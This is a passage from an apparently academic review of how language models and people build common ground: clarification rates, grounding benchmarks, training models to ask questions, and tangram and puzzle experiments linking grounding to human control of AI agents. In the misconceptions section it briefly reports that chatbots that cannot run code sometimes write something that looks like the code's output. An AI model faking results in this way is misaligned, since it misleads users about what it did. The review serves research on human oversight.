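The 18% figure for repairs may be wrong. Shaikh and colleagues also report that 10.7% of sessions among returning WildChat users were restarts, and they say this exceeds the rate of repair. That can be true only if the repair and reformulation figures were swapped somewhere in the paper. A swap would not change the total of the two. Users corrected or reworded something in about 23% of their turns with a chatbot and 7% with a person.

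Corrections also cluster. In WildChat, the chance that a conversation opened with an addressing act was 0.12, but after one addressing act, the chance that the user's next turn was another was 0.30. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 0.08 to 0.32. One misunderstanding may well cause the next, for instance because the chatbot builds on its own wrong answer. But some requests are harder and some users are fussier, and either difference would produce clustering even if one misunderstanding never caused another.

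### Whether chatbots clarify less than people do

According to the paper's abstract, language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans in this comparison are the users, who did so in 6% of their turns, while the models did so in 2%. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also did so in 2% of their turns, so the chatbots did no worse on this measure than people in the same role.

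Users and assistants have different things to clarify. Users know what they want and have to make sense of long answers, so it isn't surprising that they ask what parts of those answers mean. The human sample is also small, with 490 dialogues compared with more than 55,000 from WildChat. Shaikh and colleagues count 980 messages in those 490 dialogues, and if half of them came from assistants, 2% of the assistants' messages would be about ten. They also warn that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult.

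Much of the study holds up, although its headline is not a sound comparison of chatbots with human assistants. Chatbots and human assistants both clarified in 2% of turns, but users had to correct something in 23% of turns with chatbots and 7% with human assistants. The conversations with chatbots therefore seem to have needed more clarification. Human assistants also asked more than half as many follow-up questions as their users did, while chatbots asked hardly any. A question about what the user wants can prevent a mistake whether it is labelled a clarification or a follow-up. The logs can't show how many of the corrections an earlier question would have prevented.

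### The "Grounding Gaps" paper and preference training

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 100 conversations from each of three collections in which one party acts as an expert: someone supporting a person in distress, an English teacher, or a persuader asking for donations. At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own reply, which the study compared with the human's. On average, the model's replies were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act, such as a follow-up question. In the emotional support conversations, humans asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns and clarified in 3%, while the model asked follow-up questions in 11% and never clarified.

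The gap varied. GPT-3.5 asked the English students follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did (12% of turns for both). Supporting someone in distress consists largely of asking questions, so the result probably overstates the gap for requests such as a recipe.

The paper's rates are now mainly of historical interest, but Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues also looked for a cause. After a chatbot's basic training on text, developers usually train it in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. The researchers put an open model, Mistral 7B, through both stages and saved ten versions during each. For every version they calculated kappa again, this time to measure whether the model's grounding acts came at the same points in the conversation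 as the human expert's. Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on this agreement, but it fell as preference training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

This may be because of the preference data, in which 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A judge who sees a single reply can't see what a question would have led to, so the question looks like a failure to answer.

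Preference training mostly worsened the timing of Mistral's acts that build common ground, and did not always make them less frequent. After training, the model acknowledged what the user had said in about 19% of its turns, up from 12% before and more than the human supporters' 13%, but at points that matched theirs less well. In a second set of open models, the acts also became rarer overall. Saying "I understand" more often but in the wrong places is arguably worse for the user than saying it less often.

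The earlier paper found that GPT-3.5 produced far fewer acknowledgements than people in 2023, while the later one found that chatbots produced too many in 2025. Different definitions explain at least part of this apparent contradiction. The earlier paper counted a turn only if it did nothing but acknowledge, while the later one also counted an "I understand" that opens a long answer. A bare "I see" gives the other person a chance to object before the conversation moves on, which an "I understand" at the top of a finished answer does not.

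### Predicting trouble: the forecaster and RIFTS

Shaikh and colleagues wanted to find requests where a chatbot should ask a question before answering. They took WildChat conversations and, after each user message, inserted a tag for the kind of grounding act in the user's next message. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on this text. Given a new request, the model estimates the probability of each kind of act in the user's next message, before any chatbot has replied.

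This prediction is hard, and the forecaster does only slightly better than chance. Its area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, averaged 0.61. Guessing scores 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini with a few examples in its prompt scored 0.51.

Although the forecaster is weak overall, it can still be right about the cases where it is most confident. The researchers used the most confident of its correct predictions to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 requests in four groups of roughly equal size. When a request led the user to follow up, a reply must contain a follow-up to score. When it led to clarification or correction, the reply must ask for clarification. When it led to no grounding act, the reply must do neither.

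Seven models averaged 23% accuracy on a test set of 578 requests, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 27%. The models were right on 96% of the 139 requests that needed no question and on about 2% of the others. They behaved almost exactly like a program that never asks a question, which would score 24%.

It is less clear than the scores suggest whether the models should have asked for clarification. Some requests are plainly incomplete, such as a block of code with no instruction. But "What causes tailbone pain?" can be answered usefully as it stands, even if a good doctor would ask about a recent fall. One request for a football prediction is in the benchmark because the models had no live information, which they could not have got by asking the user. *Generation Space Size* (2025), which reuses RIFTS to study ambiguous prompts, also interprets the labels differently, treating the requests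 that led to follow-ups as successes. A user who asks for a longer story, for example, may have liked the first one.

The researchers also tried adding instructions to the prompt based on the forecaster's predictions. When it predicted trouble, they told the model to ask for clarification, and when it predicted a follow-up, they told the model to answer and then ask a follow-up question. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%, twice the score of the best model without them. The test favours this method because a closely related forecaster chose the questions. Still, the result shows that a small model can ask when instructed to, so the older models' failure to ask was at least partly a tendency they acquired in training.

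### Newer models ask more

The published RIFTS scores stop at models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) covers the next generation. It tested 25 models on 500 invented requests, each missing crucial information. OpenAI's o3 graded each reply, starting from ten points and deducting four if the reply's questions missed the most important gap. The average score was 24%, and twelve of the older models scored under 10%. But GPT-5 (with and without extended reasoning), Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%.

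So by late 2025 it was no longer true that chatbots never ask for clarification, but it is harder to judge how much they had changed. Every request in this part of the benchmark calls for a clarifying question, so a model that asked about everything would do well on it. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% here, though a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on fewer than 5% of the RIFTS requests that called for it. The October 2024 version also can't be relied on to ask, since its score dropped when Sturgeon and colleagues added almost anything to the request, even a word limit.

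Earlier models were criticized for not asking questions, while models from 2026 are criticized for asking poor ones. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and lets an agent question a simulated user. Among the trials in which agents asked anything, a judging model found that GPT-5.2 sought more clarification than it needed in 38%, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed. This is consistent with missing questions causing failures, though hard tasks could cause both.

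Asking more questions doesn't reliably help either. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because irrelevant answers cluttered the model's context. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that the user could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. This fits the principle of least collaborative effort, since a question is worth asking only if it saves at least as much effort as the user spends on it.

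### Training models to ask

Prompting is the simplest way to make a model ask questions, but it works badly. When Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of turns, compared with 28% for people, and its clarifying questions still didn't come where people's did. Three years later, in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found a similar problem. With prompting alone, models asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

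The alternative is to change what training rewards. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, start from the problem that the preference data revealed, which is that judging one reply at a time gives a question no credit for what it leads to. They score a reply by the conversations that might follow it:

MR(m) = E[R(whole conversation | g)]

Here m is the reply, g is the user's goal, and the expectation E averages over possible continuations after m. The reward R is task success plus a judging model's score for interactivity, minus a penalty for length. Since the researchers couldn't ask real people to continue thousands of conversations, they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user for the next few turns.

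In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One possible reply immediately gives complete code, which also removes common words even though the user didn't ask for that. Another reply first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the finished code, but the new reward scores the questions higher because the simulated user's answers lead to code that works.

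After this training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, passed more coding tests (13.0% instead of 9.3%) and solved more mathematics problems (16.5% instead of 11.0%) in simulated conversations, though both scores remained low. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said that the trained model asked for information they had already given, which is also a grounding failure.

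The trained model also sometimes asked for clarification when none was needed. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues therefore reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. At the end of the conversation, the model gains or loses reward depending on whether the query really was ambiguous. Each question then earns a further amount based on how much the user's reply helps:

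log p(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(correct answer | conversation without it)

A fixed copy of a language model supplies the probabilities. If the user's reply makes the correct answer no more likely, the question gets no credit. This comes close to measuring what a grounding act should do, but it requires a known correct answer, which many of the decisions that people want to control don't have.

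### False signs of understanding

All this training aims to improve what the system knows about the user. Control also depends on whether the user correctly judges what the system has understood, and signs of understanding from the system can mislead the user about this.

A person who approves a proposal usually can't check every part of it, so she looks where something seems off. A "pardon?", an odd question or a slightly wrong answer, like the one about the surveyor, tells her where to look. An acknowledgement doesn't show how the system has read her request. It should raise her confidence only to the extent that

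P("I understand" | the system has understood) / P("I understand" | it hasn't)

is greater than 1. If a chatbot produces the phrase about equally often in both cases, the ratio is close to 1 and the phrase tells her nothing. It still sounds like a colleague's "I understand", and a colleague who was lost would usually have said so. She then loses the cue that would have made her check. Shaikh and colleagues describe the chatbots' acknowledgements as giving "a false sense of 'understanding'", and found it especially surprising given how often users had to repair and clarify.

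The same thing can happen with whole answers. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 WildChat conversations about Python and read the 754 most likely to involve a user's mistaken belief about the chatbot. Among the common misconceptions, explicit refusals were rarest where the chatbot could most easily fake compliance. For example, a chatbot that can't run code can still write something that looks like the code's output. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which draws on people's evaluations of chatbot answers, reaches the similar view that mistakes are harder to find when the language more closely resembles understanding.

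A clarifying question helps establish common ground, which could make it safer than an acknowledgement. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a pair of earbuds. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement that stayed on the screen throughout. In one case, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves, then recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

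The people who had answered questions felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the recommendation (55 seconds on average, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). They accepted more of the correct ones too (76%, compared with 61%), so the gap between correct and faulty was about the same in both groups, at 24 and 22 percentage points. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept recommendations, correct or faulty, but not much worse at telling them apart. Ratings of general trust didn't differ, so a survey about trust would not have shown the change.

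People most often accepted a faulty recommendation when the fault lay in a part that a question had covered, as with the lock. They accepted 60% of these recommendations, and 43% of those whose fault lay elsewhere. Personalisation may explain some of the difference, because the parts covered by a question also followed the person's stated preference, while the other part followed a preference chosen at random. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting what one asked for. Real assistants both ask questions and follow the answers, so their users may still be more likely to accept faults in the parts they were asked about.

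This complicates the argument that grounding leads to control. Answering a question about installation established common ground only on installation, but people apparently took it as evidence about the delivery date too. Marta could have made the same mistake if her agent had asked whether to email the owners before archiving their accounts. She would have answered, the agent would have sent the emails as she wished, and she would have had even less reason to wonder what it meant by "inactive".

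Chat logs can't show how common misunderstandings are, because they record only the ones somebody noticed. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites work showing that people in conversation start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and less readily when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. If so, the 23% of turns in which chatbot users corrected something is a lower bound on how often misunderstandings occurred, and some conversations went smoothly only because nobody checked.

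O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tools should show users their capabilities outside the conversation. It would also help if they showed what they had understood of a user's request there. Zheng and colleagues' participants had to compare a one-week deadline on one side of the screen with a fluent paragraph on the other. A line that put "needed within 7 days" next to "arrives in 14" would have shown them the mismatch, even if they felt well understood.

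## Naming abstract shapes with an AI partner

Researchers can also use a laboratory task with a known right answer to count the misunderstandings that participants don't notice. For decades, psychologists have used a task with tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes and have no standard names. Two people talk until they think they have the same figure in mind, and the researchers check whether they do.

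### How a description becomes a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated two students on either side of an opaque screen and gave each the same 12 figures on cards. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order by talking with the director. They repeated this six times, with a new order each time. Directors needed long descriptions at first but only a few words by the end. For example, the "person ice skating that has two arms" might become "the ice skater".

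Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that partners work out a phrase together. They offered this account as an alternative to what they call the literary model, in which a speaker refers to things as if writing for distant readers. The speaker in that model produces one adequate phrase and takes sole responsibility for it.

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" in 1996 for the agreement such partners reach. Two people who settle on "the ice skater" agree, for the time being, to see the figure as a skater, while another pair may see a ballerina. Brennan and Clark found that partners within a conversation came to use the same terms for an object, but people in two separate conversations had only a 10% chance of choosing the same ones.

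Shortened names are evidence of common ground because they depend on the earlier conversation. A newcomer might not know which figure "the ice skater" meant, so a director who uses the phrase is relying on what the matcher has already accepted. But speakers also shorten names out of laziness, so the evidence is good only if the matcher keeps choosing correctly and the pair keep using the same words.

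People seem to understand a conversation better when they take part in it than when they only listen. In 1989 Michael Schober and Clark had extra people listen to the conversations and try to arrange the figures themselves. These overhearers did worse than the matchers, who could object or ask questions. A manager who reads the transcript of someone else's session with an AI agent is in much the same position as an overhearer.

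A familiar name may also help the speaker. *When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003) distinguishes two explanations for why partners reuse words. They may remember that a word went with an object, or they may have an agreement with a particular partner. Psychologists still disagree about how much the partner matters. Barr and Keysar (2002) found that after listeners had settled on a name with one speaker, they identified the object about as quickly when a new speaker used that name as when the original speaker did.

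### Human, AI and mixed pairs

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) ran a typed version of the task with 109 people and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each pair described the same 10 figures over 50 rounds, split into five blocks, with every figure appearing once per block. The partners took turns as director. The director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure, and both then saw which figure was right. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model.

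| | Human pairs | Mixed pairs | AI pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in the first block | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Accuracy by the end | 93% | about 70% | 99% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | between the other two | 58 |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | about 30 | 56 |
| Overlap in wording at the start | 0.23 | 0.23 | highest of the three |
| Overlap in wording at the end | 0.43 | 0.30 | about twice the human pairs' |

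The overlap score compares two successive descriptions of the same figure. It divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in both combined, so a score of 1 means both contain the same words.

Human pairs showed the classic pattern. The AI pairs, each two copies of GPT-5, became almost perfect without getting noticeably briefer. Mixed pairs improved too, but they were still failing in about three rounds out of ten at the end.

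People and GPT-5 described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions relied on an analogy such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% in AI pairs. The AI pairs mostly listed shapes and positions or combined such lists with analogies. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the model didn't adopt. People also wrote longer messages to the model than to each other.

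The most worrying result for control is that when GPT-5 described figures to a person, evidence that she had understood a description made no detectable difference to how the model described that figure next time. She had shown her understanding by choosing the right figure. In every other combination, Jones and colleagues found that directors reused more of the wording of a figure's last description if it had worked.

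In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages to people were now about as short as those in human pairs, and wording that had worked was more likely to be reused. But accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs, as did the overlap in wording, so brevity was not the main thing the human-AI pairs lacked. Pairs of GPT-5 copies given the same instructions were accurate and brief, although the researchers had refined the instructions by testing them on AI pairs.

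The instructions did more to make GPT-5 seem human. With them, 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% without them and 84% for real people. A partner can therefore seem human and still be hard to understand.

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to start with a shared "interpretative stance". If both are inclined to see a figure as a dancer, a name one suggests will make sense to the other. Two people share many such inclinations, and so do two copies of a model. On this view, the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair, not to either partner alone. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure anyone's stance directly.

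### Free conversation about baskets

Matchers in that experiment couldn't ask questions, which might have hurt the mixed pairs. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let partners exchange as many messages as they liked. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which process both images and text. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher picked them out of 16. The director stayed the same for all four rounds, so the results show whether problems arise when the model is directing or matching. The model was GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off so that it would answer quickly.

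| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four at the start, with no improvement |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | Began at 85%, then fell by about 15 points a round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |

One human pair settled on the name "scary rodent" for a basket, which came partly from the matcher's words. Another director referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which only that pair would understand. The AI partners never mentioned a past shared with their human partners in this way.

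GPT-5.2 behaved more like a speaker in the literary model. As director, it produced long, complete descriptions and sometimes added details to descriptions that had already worked. As matcher, it tended to repeat whole descriptions back. Clark and Schaefer list verbatim repetition as the strongest evidence of understanding, but the model confirmed its choices whether or not there was any doubt, so its repetitions were weak evidence that it had understood. An AI matcher could ask a question, receive a suitable correction and still place the wrong basket.

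Some people who matched shapes to an AI director's descriptions tried asking clarifying questions and then gave up. They could still correct the model, but they seem to have stopped expecting corrections to help. The system's design may affect whether people keep trying. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were more willing to try to repair misunderstandings with a more human-like system.

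Accuracy fell partly because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round, which even perfect agreement on names wouldn't have prevented. Zeng and colleagues also ran a few AI pairs with reasoning switched on, with at most two runs per setting, and these ended at between 92% and 100% accuracy. The researchers point out that accuracy didn't rise steadily, but pairs that begin above 90% have little room to improve. Their conclusion that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of an ability to build common ground therefore rests more on its wordiness than on its accuracy.

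Another small follow-up supports the idea of a shared stance. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy ended at 50% whichever model was the director. When they paired GPT-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy ended at 63% with Claude as director and 8% with GPT-5.2 as director. Two partners apparently don't interpret the baskets the same way just because both are AI systems.

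### Taking away the shared history

Two partners can use the same words because they agreed on them, or because each would use them with anyone. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, distinguished between these explanations by constructing pairs who had never met. They used recordings of 42 human pairs playing a tangram game and had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a version of it.

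Suppose Priya and Tom have come to call a figure "the batman", while in another game Lena and Omar call it "the tent". Wang and colleagues would combine Priya's side of a round about this figure with Omar's side of a round about the same figure. Priya and Omar are both practised at describing it, but not with each other. The researchers also matched the rounds by position in the game and, as far as they could, by number of turns and outcome. If partners' words match because of a pact, the match should mostly disappear in these pseudo-pairs, but it should remain if the words match because everyone describes the figure that way.

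About one in five turns in real human conversations contained wording that the partners shared, while turns in the pseudo-pairs rarely did. The odds of shared wording were almost seven times higher in the real pairs. For GPT-5, an average of 98% of turns contained shared wording in both the real pairs and the pseudo-pairs. The agents wrote descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", and an agent from a different game would write much the same.

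The agents' descriptions also stayed long. Late in their games, people used roughly 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90% as many. The agents chose correctly in 95% of rounds, but they failed more often as the game went on, when a history of agreed names should have been most useful.

This study is strong evidence that shared wording is an unreliable sign of a pact, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 can't form one. The main measure was only whether a turn contained any shared wording, and the agents' turns were about eight times as long as people's, so their score would be close to 100% with or without a pact. A finer measure of how much wording the agents reused did show a modest difference between real pairs and pseudo-pairs. The agents also had less chance to develop names, because a game ended as soon as one of them gave away the target's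 label. Each figure came up 1.7 times per game on average, compared with 3.9 times for people.

### Why the results for AI pairs differ

An earlier study, *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025), found that AI pairs could hardly do the task. It compared pairs of AI agents with existing data on human pairs over six rounds. The human pairs' accuracy rose from 78% to 96%. The AI pairs' accuracy stayed between 10% and 30%, even though they had the full conversation and reports of their accuracy, and the directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate. Guessing among the 12 figures would give about 8%.

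If the descriptions were good, the problem was probably matching them to the figures. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, reports that Zhao and Conwell used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Bingham tested six simpler image-matching models on people's descriptions of the same tangrams. The models chose correctly 15–39% of the time, compared with 77–80% for people. These six aren't chatbots, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a pair can't settle on a name for a figure the matcher can't find, so Zhao and Conwell's result may reflect trouble with vision more than with forming conventions.

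GPT-5 could see the figures well enough to get past this stage. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, it also received the right answer after every round. An AI matcher with the whole transcript could look for an earlier description that closely resembled the new one and choose the figure it referred to. This would explain how AI pairs went from 56% to 86% accuracy by the second block without shortening their descriptions.

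It would also fit the pseudo-pair result. The agents may use much the same wording with any partner, but the record of which wording went with which figure comes from a particular game. Replacing one partner halfway through a game with a fresh copy of the model that doesn't have the transcript would test this. If accuracy fell back to about 56%, the pair's success would have depended on their history. None of these studies included this test.

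The studies agree more about pairs that include people. In all three experiments that followed human pairs over repeated rounds with a fixed set of figures or baskets, accuracy rose from around 80% to above 90%. Both studies of mixed human-AI pairs found that these did worse than human pairs, even though the studies used different objects, rules and versions of GPT-5. How well mixed pairs do matters more for human control than how well two copies of a model do together, though both versions date from 2025 and newer models may do better. High accuracy between AI agents could even mislead a supervisor, because it doesn't show that she could follow their messages.

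### Whether an AI system can hold common ground

Some researchers would say that no result on this task could show common ground between a person and a language model. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes common ground as the overlap between people's models of the physical, social and mental worlds. In his view, language models have no stable representation of this overlap, so they converse without common ground. In a related criticism cited by Shaikh and colleagues, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models produce text without communicative intention or a model of the reader's state of mind.

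Worden also questions the reliability of neural networks, which he compares to a calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Such a calculator may pass 120 tests, but nobody can infer that it will pass the next one, because there is no simple theory of how it works. He therefore thinks an AI system needs an explicit model of its common ground with the user, built with conventional software whose properties engineers can prove. Zeng and colleagues saw some of the instability that worries him. A description that had led to the right basket in one round sometimes led to the wrong one later.

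But this argument would also count against relying on people. Nobody has a simple theory of a colleague's brain, yet we still depend on colleagues to remember the names we agreed on, because they have been reliable and we notice when they get one wrong.

A functional reading applies the same standard to a machine. On this reading, a person and a system have common ground if they coordinate reliably, if that coordination depends on their earlier exchanges, and if the system adjusts when its partner changes. No further condition about inner beliefs is needed. The psychology of conversation gives this view some support. Jones and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether people form conventions by reasoning about each other's minds or through simpler processes, such as repeating words they have recently heard. If the simpler processes are enough for people, it would be odd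 to require more of a model.

The functional reading can be tested, and the human-AI pairs mostly fail. They weren't reliable, and without special instructions GPT-5 didn't build on descriptions that its human partner had understood. AI pairs are more reliable and probably use their history, but the pseudo-pair results suggest that their wording depends little on who the partner is. Both sides can therefore agree that the models in these experiments had little common ground with people, though they would disagree about a future system that passed all three tests.

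Such a system may be possible. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model both for being understood and for using few words, and Jones and colleagues report that it then formed conventions with human listeners. The model was always the speaker, however. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), working with a text-only game in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models to shorten their messages by up to 26%. Such training makes shortening weaker evidence of understanding. A person's descriptions shrink because her partner has understood, but a model rewarded for brevity might shorten its messages even if its partner hasn't understood. Researchers would then have to rely on accuracy and on what happens when the partner changes.

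*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) describes a matcher that keeps the explicit record Worden wants. It keeps separate lists of names it treats as agreed, names still under negotiation, and names it has ruled out. If "lady facing right, diamond head" could fit three figures, all three stay under negotiation, and later descriptions narrow them down. When only one figure fits, the matcher records an agreement.

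The program's first choice was right only 42% of the time after a single description, and the program can't yet reply to the director. An entry that the director has never seen isn't common ground by any definition. Still, a person could read the lists and correct a wrong entry before it caused trouble.

### What a shared name leaves out

Tangram tasks may understate how well human-AI pairs would communicate at work. Researchers chose the figures because they have no standard names, whereas workplace words such as "invoice" have established meanings that both people and language models have learned.

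The task is also much easier than judging a plan. The director knows the target, so neither partner has to decide whether it is a good choice or work out what will happen next. Both want the same result, and a wrong choice has no consequences outside the game.

Using a name successfully doesn't by itself prove that two partners share more than the label. Both may say "the ice skater" while one takes a triangle for an arm and the other takes it for a leg. They would find every figure correctly and discover the difference only if one of them mentioned the skater's arm. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports that 151 human pairs carried their conventions over to figures they hadn't practised on together, which suggests that human pairs often do share more than a label.

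Marta and her agent both said "inactive accounts", so they would have scored perfectly on overlap in wording. A tangram matcher has to choose a figure, which exposes any difference in what two people mean. Neither Marta nor the agent had to point to the accounts they meant before she approved the request. Even if they had, to judge the plan Marta would also have needed to know what archiving did to each account and whether anyone could undo it.

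## Solving a puzzle with and without a shared view

At work, the person who gives an AI system an instruction often can't see what it does. Researchers have studied this with a puzzle in which one partner knows the solution and the other moves the pieces. They vary whether the partner who knows the solution can see the other's board. Pairs of people make up for a missing view by talking more. People working with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checked less without the view and made more mistakes.

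### How two people manage without the view

Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, put pairs of students in separate rooms with linked screens and an audio connection. The Helper saw a finished pattern of four blocks. The Worker had eight blocks and had to rebuild the pattern from the Helper's descriptions. A view of the Worker's board could support situation awareness by showing the Helper how far the Worker had got, and grounding by showing whether the Worker had understood the last instruction.

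| Experiment | What the Helper saw of the board | Average time per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (12 pairs) | Live view | 51 seconds |
| | View delayed by 3 seconds | 69 seconds |
| | Nothing | 75 seconds |
| 2 (32 pairs) | Live view | 50 seconds |
| | Snapshots sent by the Worker | 73 seconds |
| | View the same way up as the Worker's | 37 seconds |
| | View flipped and rotated | 86 seconds |
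| 3 (24 pairs) | Whole board | 55 seconds |
| | An area the size of four blocks | 59 seconds |
| | An area the size of one block | 68 seconds |
| | Nothing | 92 seconds |

In the first experiment, pairs solved nearly all the puzzles correctly whether or not the Helper could see the board, but they took longer when the Helper couldn't. Clark and Krych (2004) likewise reported in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* that pairs building Lego models were much slower when the person giving instructions couldn't see the builder's workspace.

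The transcripts show how pairs spent the time. When the Helper had a live view, a Worker who heard a description moved the right block, and the Helper went on to say where it should go. Without the view, one Worker interrupted to ask how many stripes the block had, then said "I got it". The Helper kept describing the block, perhaps because "I got it" could mean either that the Worker had understood or that he had picked something up. The Helper moved on only after the Worker said it again. The Workers' own screens were the same either way, so they did the extra talking for the Helper's benefit.

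The view helped most when the blocks were hard to describe. Some pairs had blocks in plain colours and others had tartans. Without a view, pairs took much longer with the tartans, but with a live view the difference almost disappeared.

The other two experiments were designed to separate grounding from situation awareness. In one, the Helper saw both the board and the target rotated. She could still check whether they matched, but "to the left" no longer meant the same thing to both partners. Pairs took more than twice as long and used fewer spatial phrases like this, but they didn't comment on progress ("OK, it's there") any more often. In the other, the Helper had a smaller window, and pairs commented on progress more often, with no detectable change in their use of spatial phrases. Gergle and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest window may also have made it harder to agree on locations,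 so the experiments don't fully separate the two.

### The same kind of puzzle with GPT-4.1

Poelitz and colleagues built their benchmark on this task. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 by typing. The Worker now had 24 patterned pieces, many of them similar, and had to place four. The Helper saw the target but not the set of pieces. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that reused the same pieces in new arrangements. A name agreed on for a piece in one puzzle would therefore have been useful in the next.

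Half the people were Helpers and half were Workers. Half of each group were in sessions where the Helper could see the board, so each of the four combinations had ten people. In those sessions, the Helper received a snapshot of the board whenever the Worker sent a message saying a move was finished. Snapshots were much less useful than a live view in the human experiments, so the benchmark may understate how much a good view can help.

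Poelitz and colleagues measured the sessions at three levels:

| Level | What they measured | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Exact matches with the target, and the number of words and messages | Whether the pair succeeds, and with how much effort | Why a pair succeeds, or why its messages get shorter |
| Communication | How often messages present a piece, ask for clarification, repair a mistake or accept what the other has said | Whether the partners check and correct their understanding | Whether an acceptance is justified |
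| Reference | The phrases each partner uses for the pieces | Whether the partners settle on the same names | Whether they mean the same piece by a name |

No single level is enough. As with the tangrams, shorter messages are a good sign only if the pair also gets the answers right. A pair could succeed without agreeing on any names if the Helper corrected every wrong piece she saw.

### More errors and less checking

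Pairs reproduced the target exactly more often when the Helper could see the board (χ²(1) = 11.57, p < 0.001). They didn't improve significantly over the four puzzles, with or without the view. Word counts also didn't differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.65), so pairs without the view did not make up for it by talking more. Human pairs had taken longer when they lacked the view, whereas these pairs produced more wrong solutions.

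When people were Helpers, both they and GPT-4.1 made fewer clarifications and repairs without the shared view. Some drop in repairs is unavoidable, because nobody can correct a misplaced piece without knowing about it. The drop in clarifications is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4.1 could see all 24 pieces in both conditions and so had the same chance to notice when two of them fitted a description. However, some of the extra questions it asked with the shared view may have been replies to corrections, in which case the two drops are partly related.

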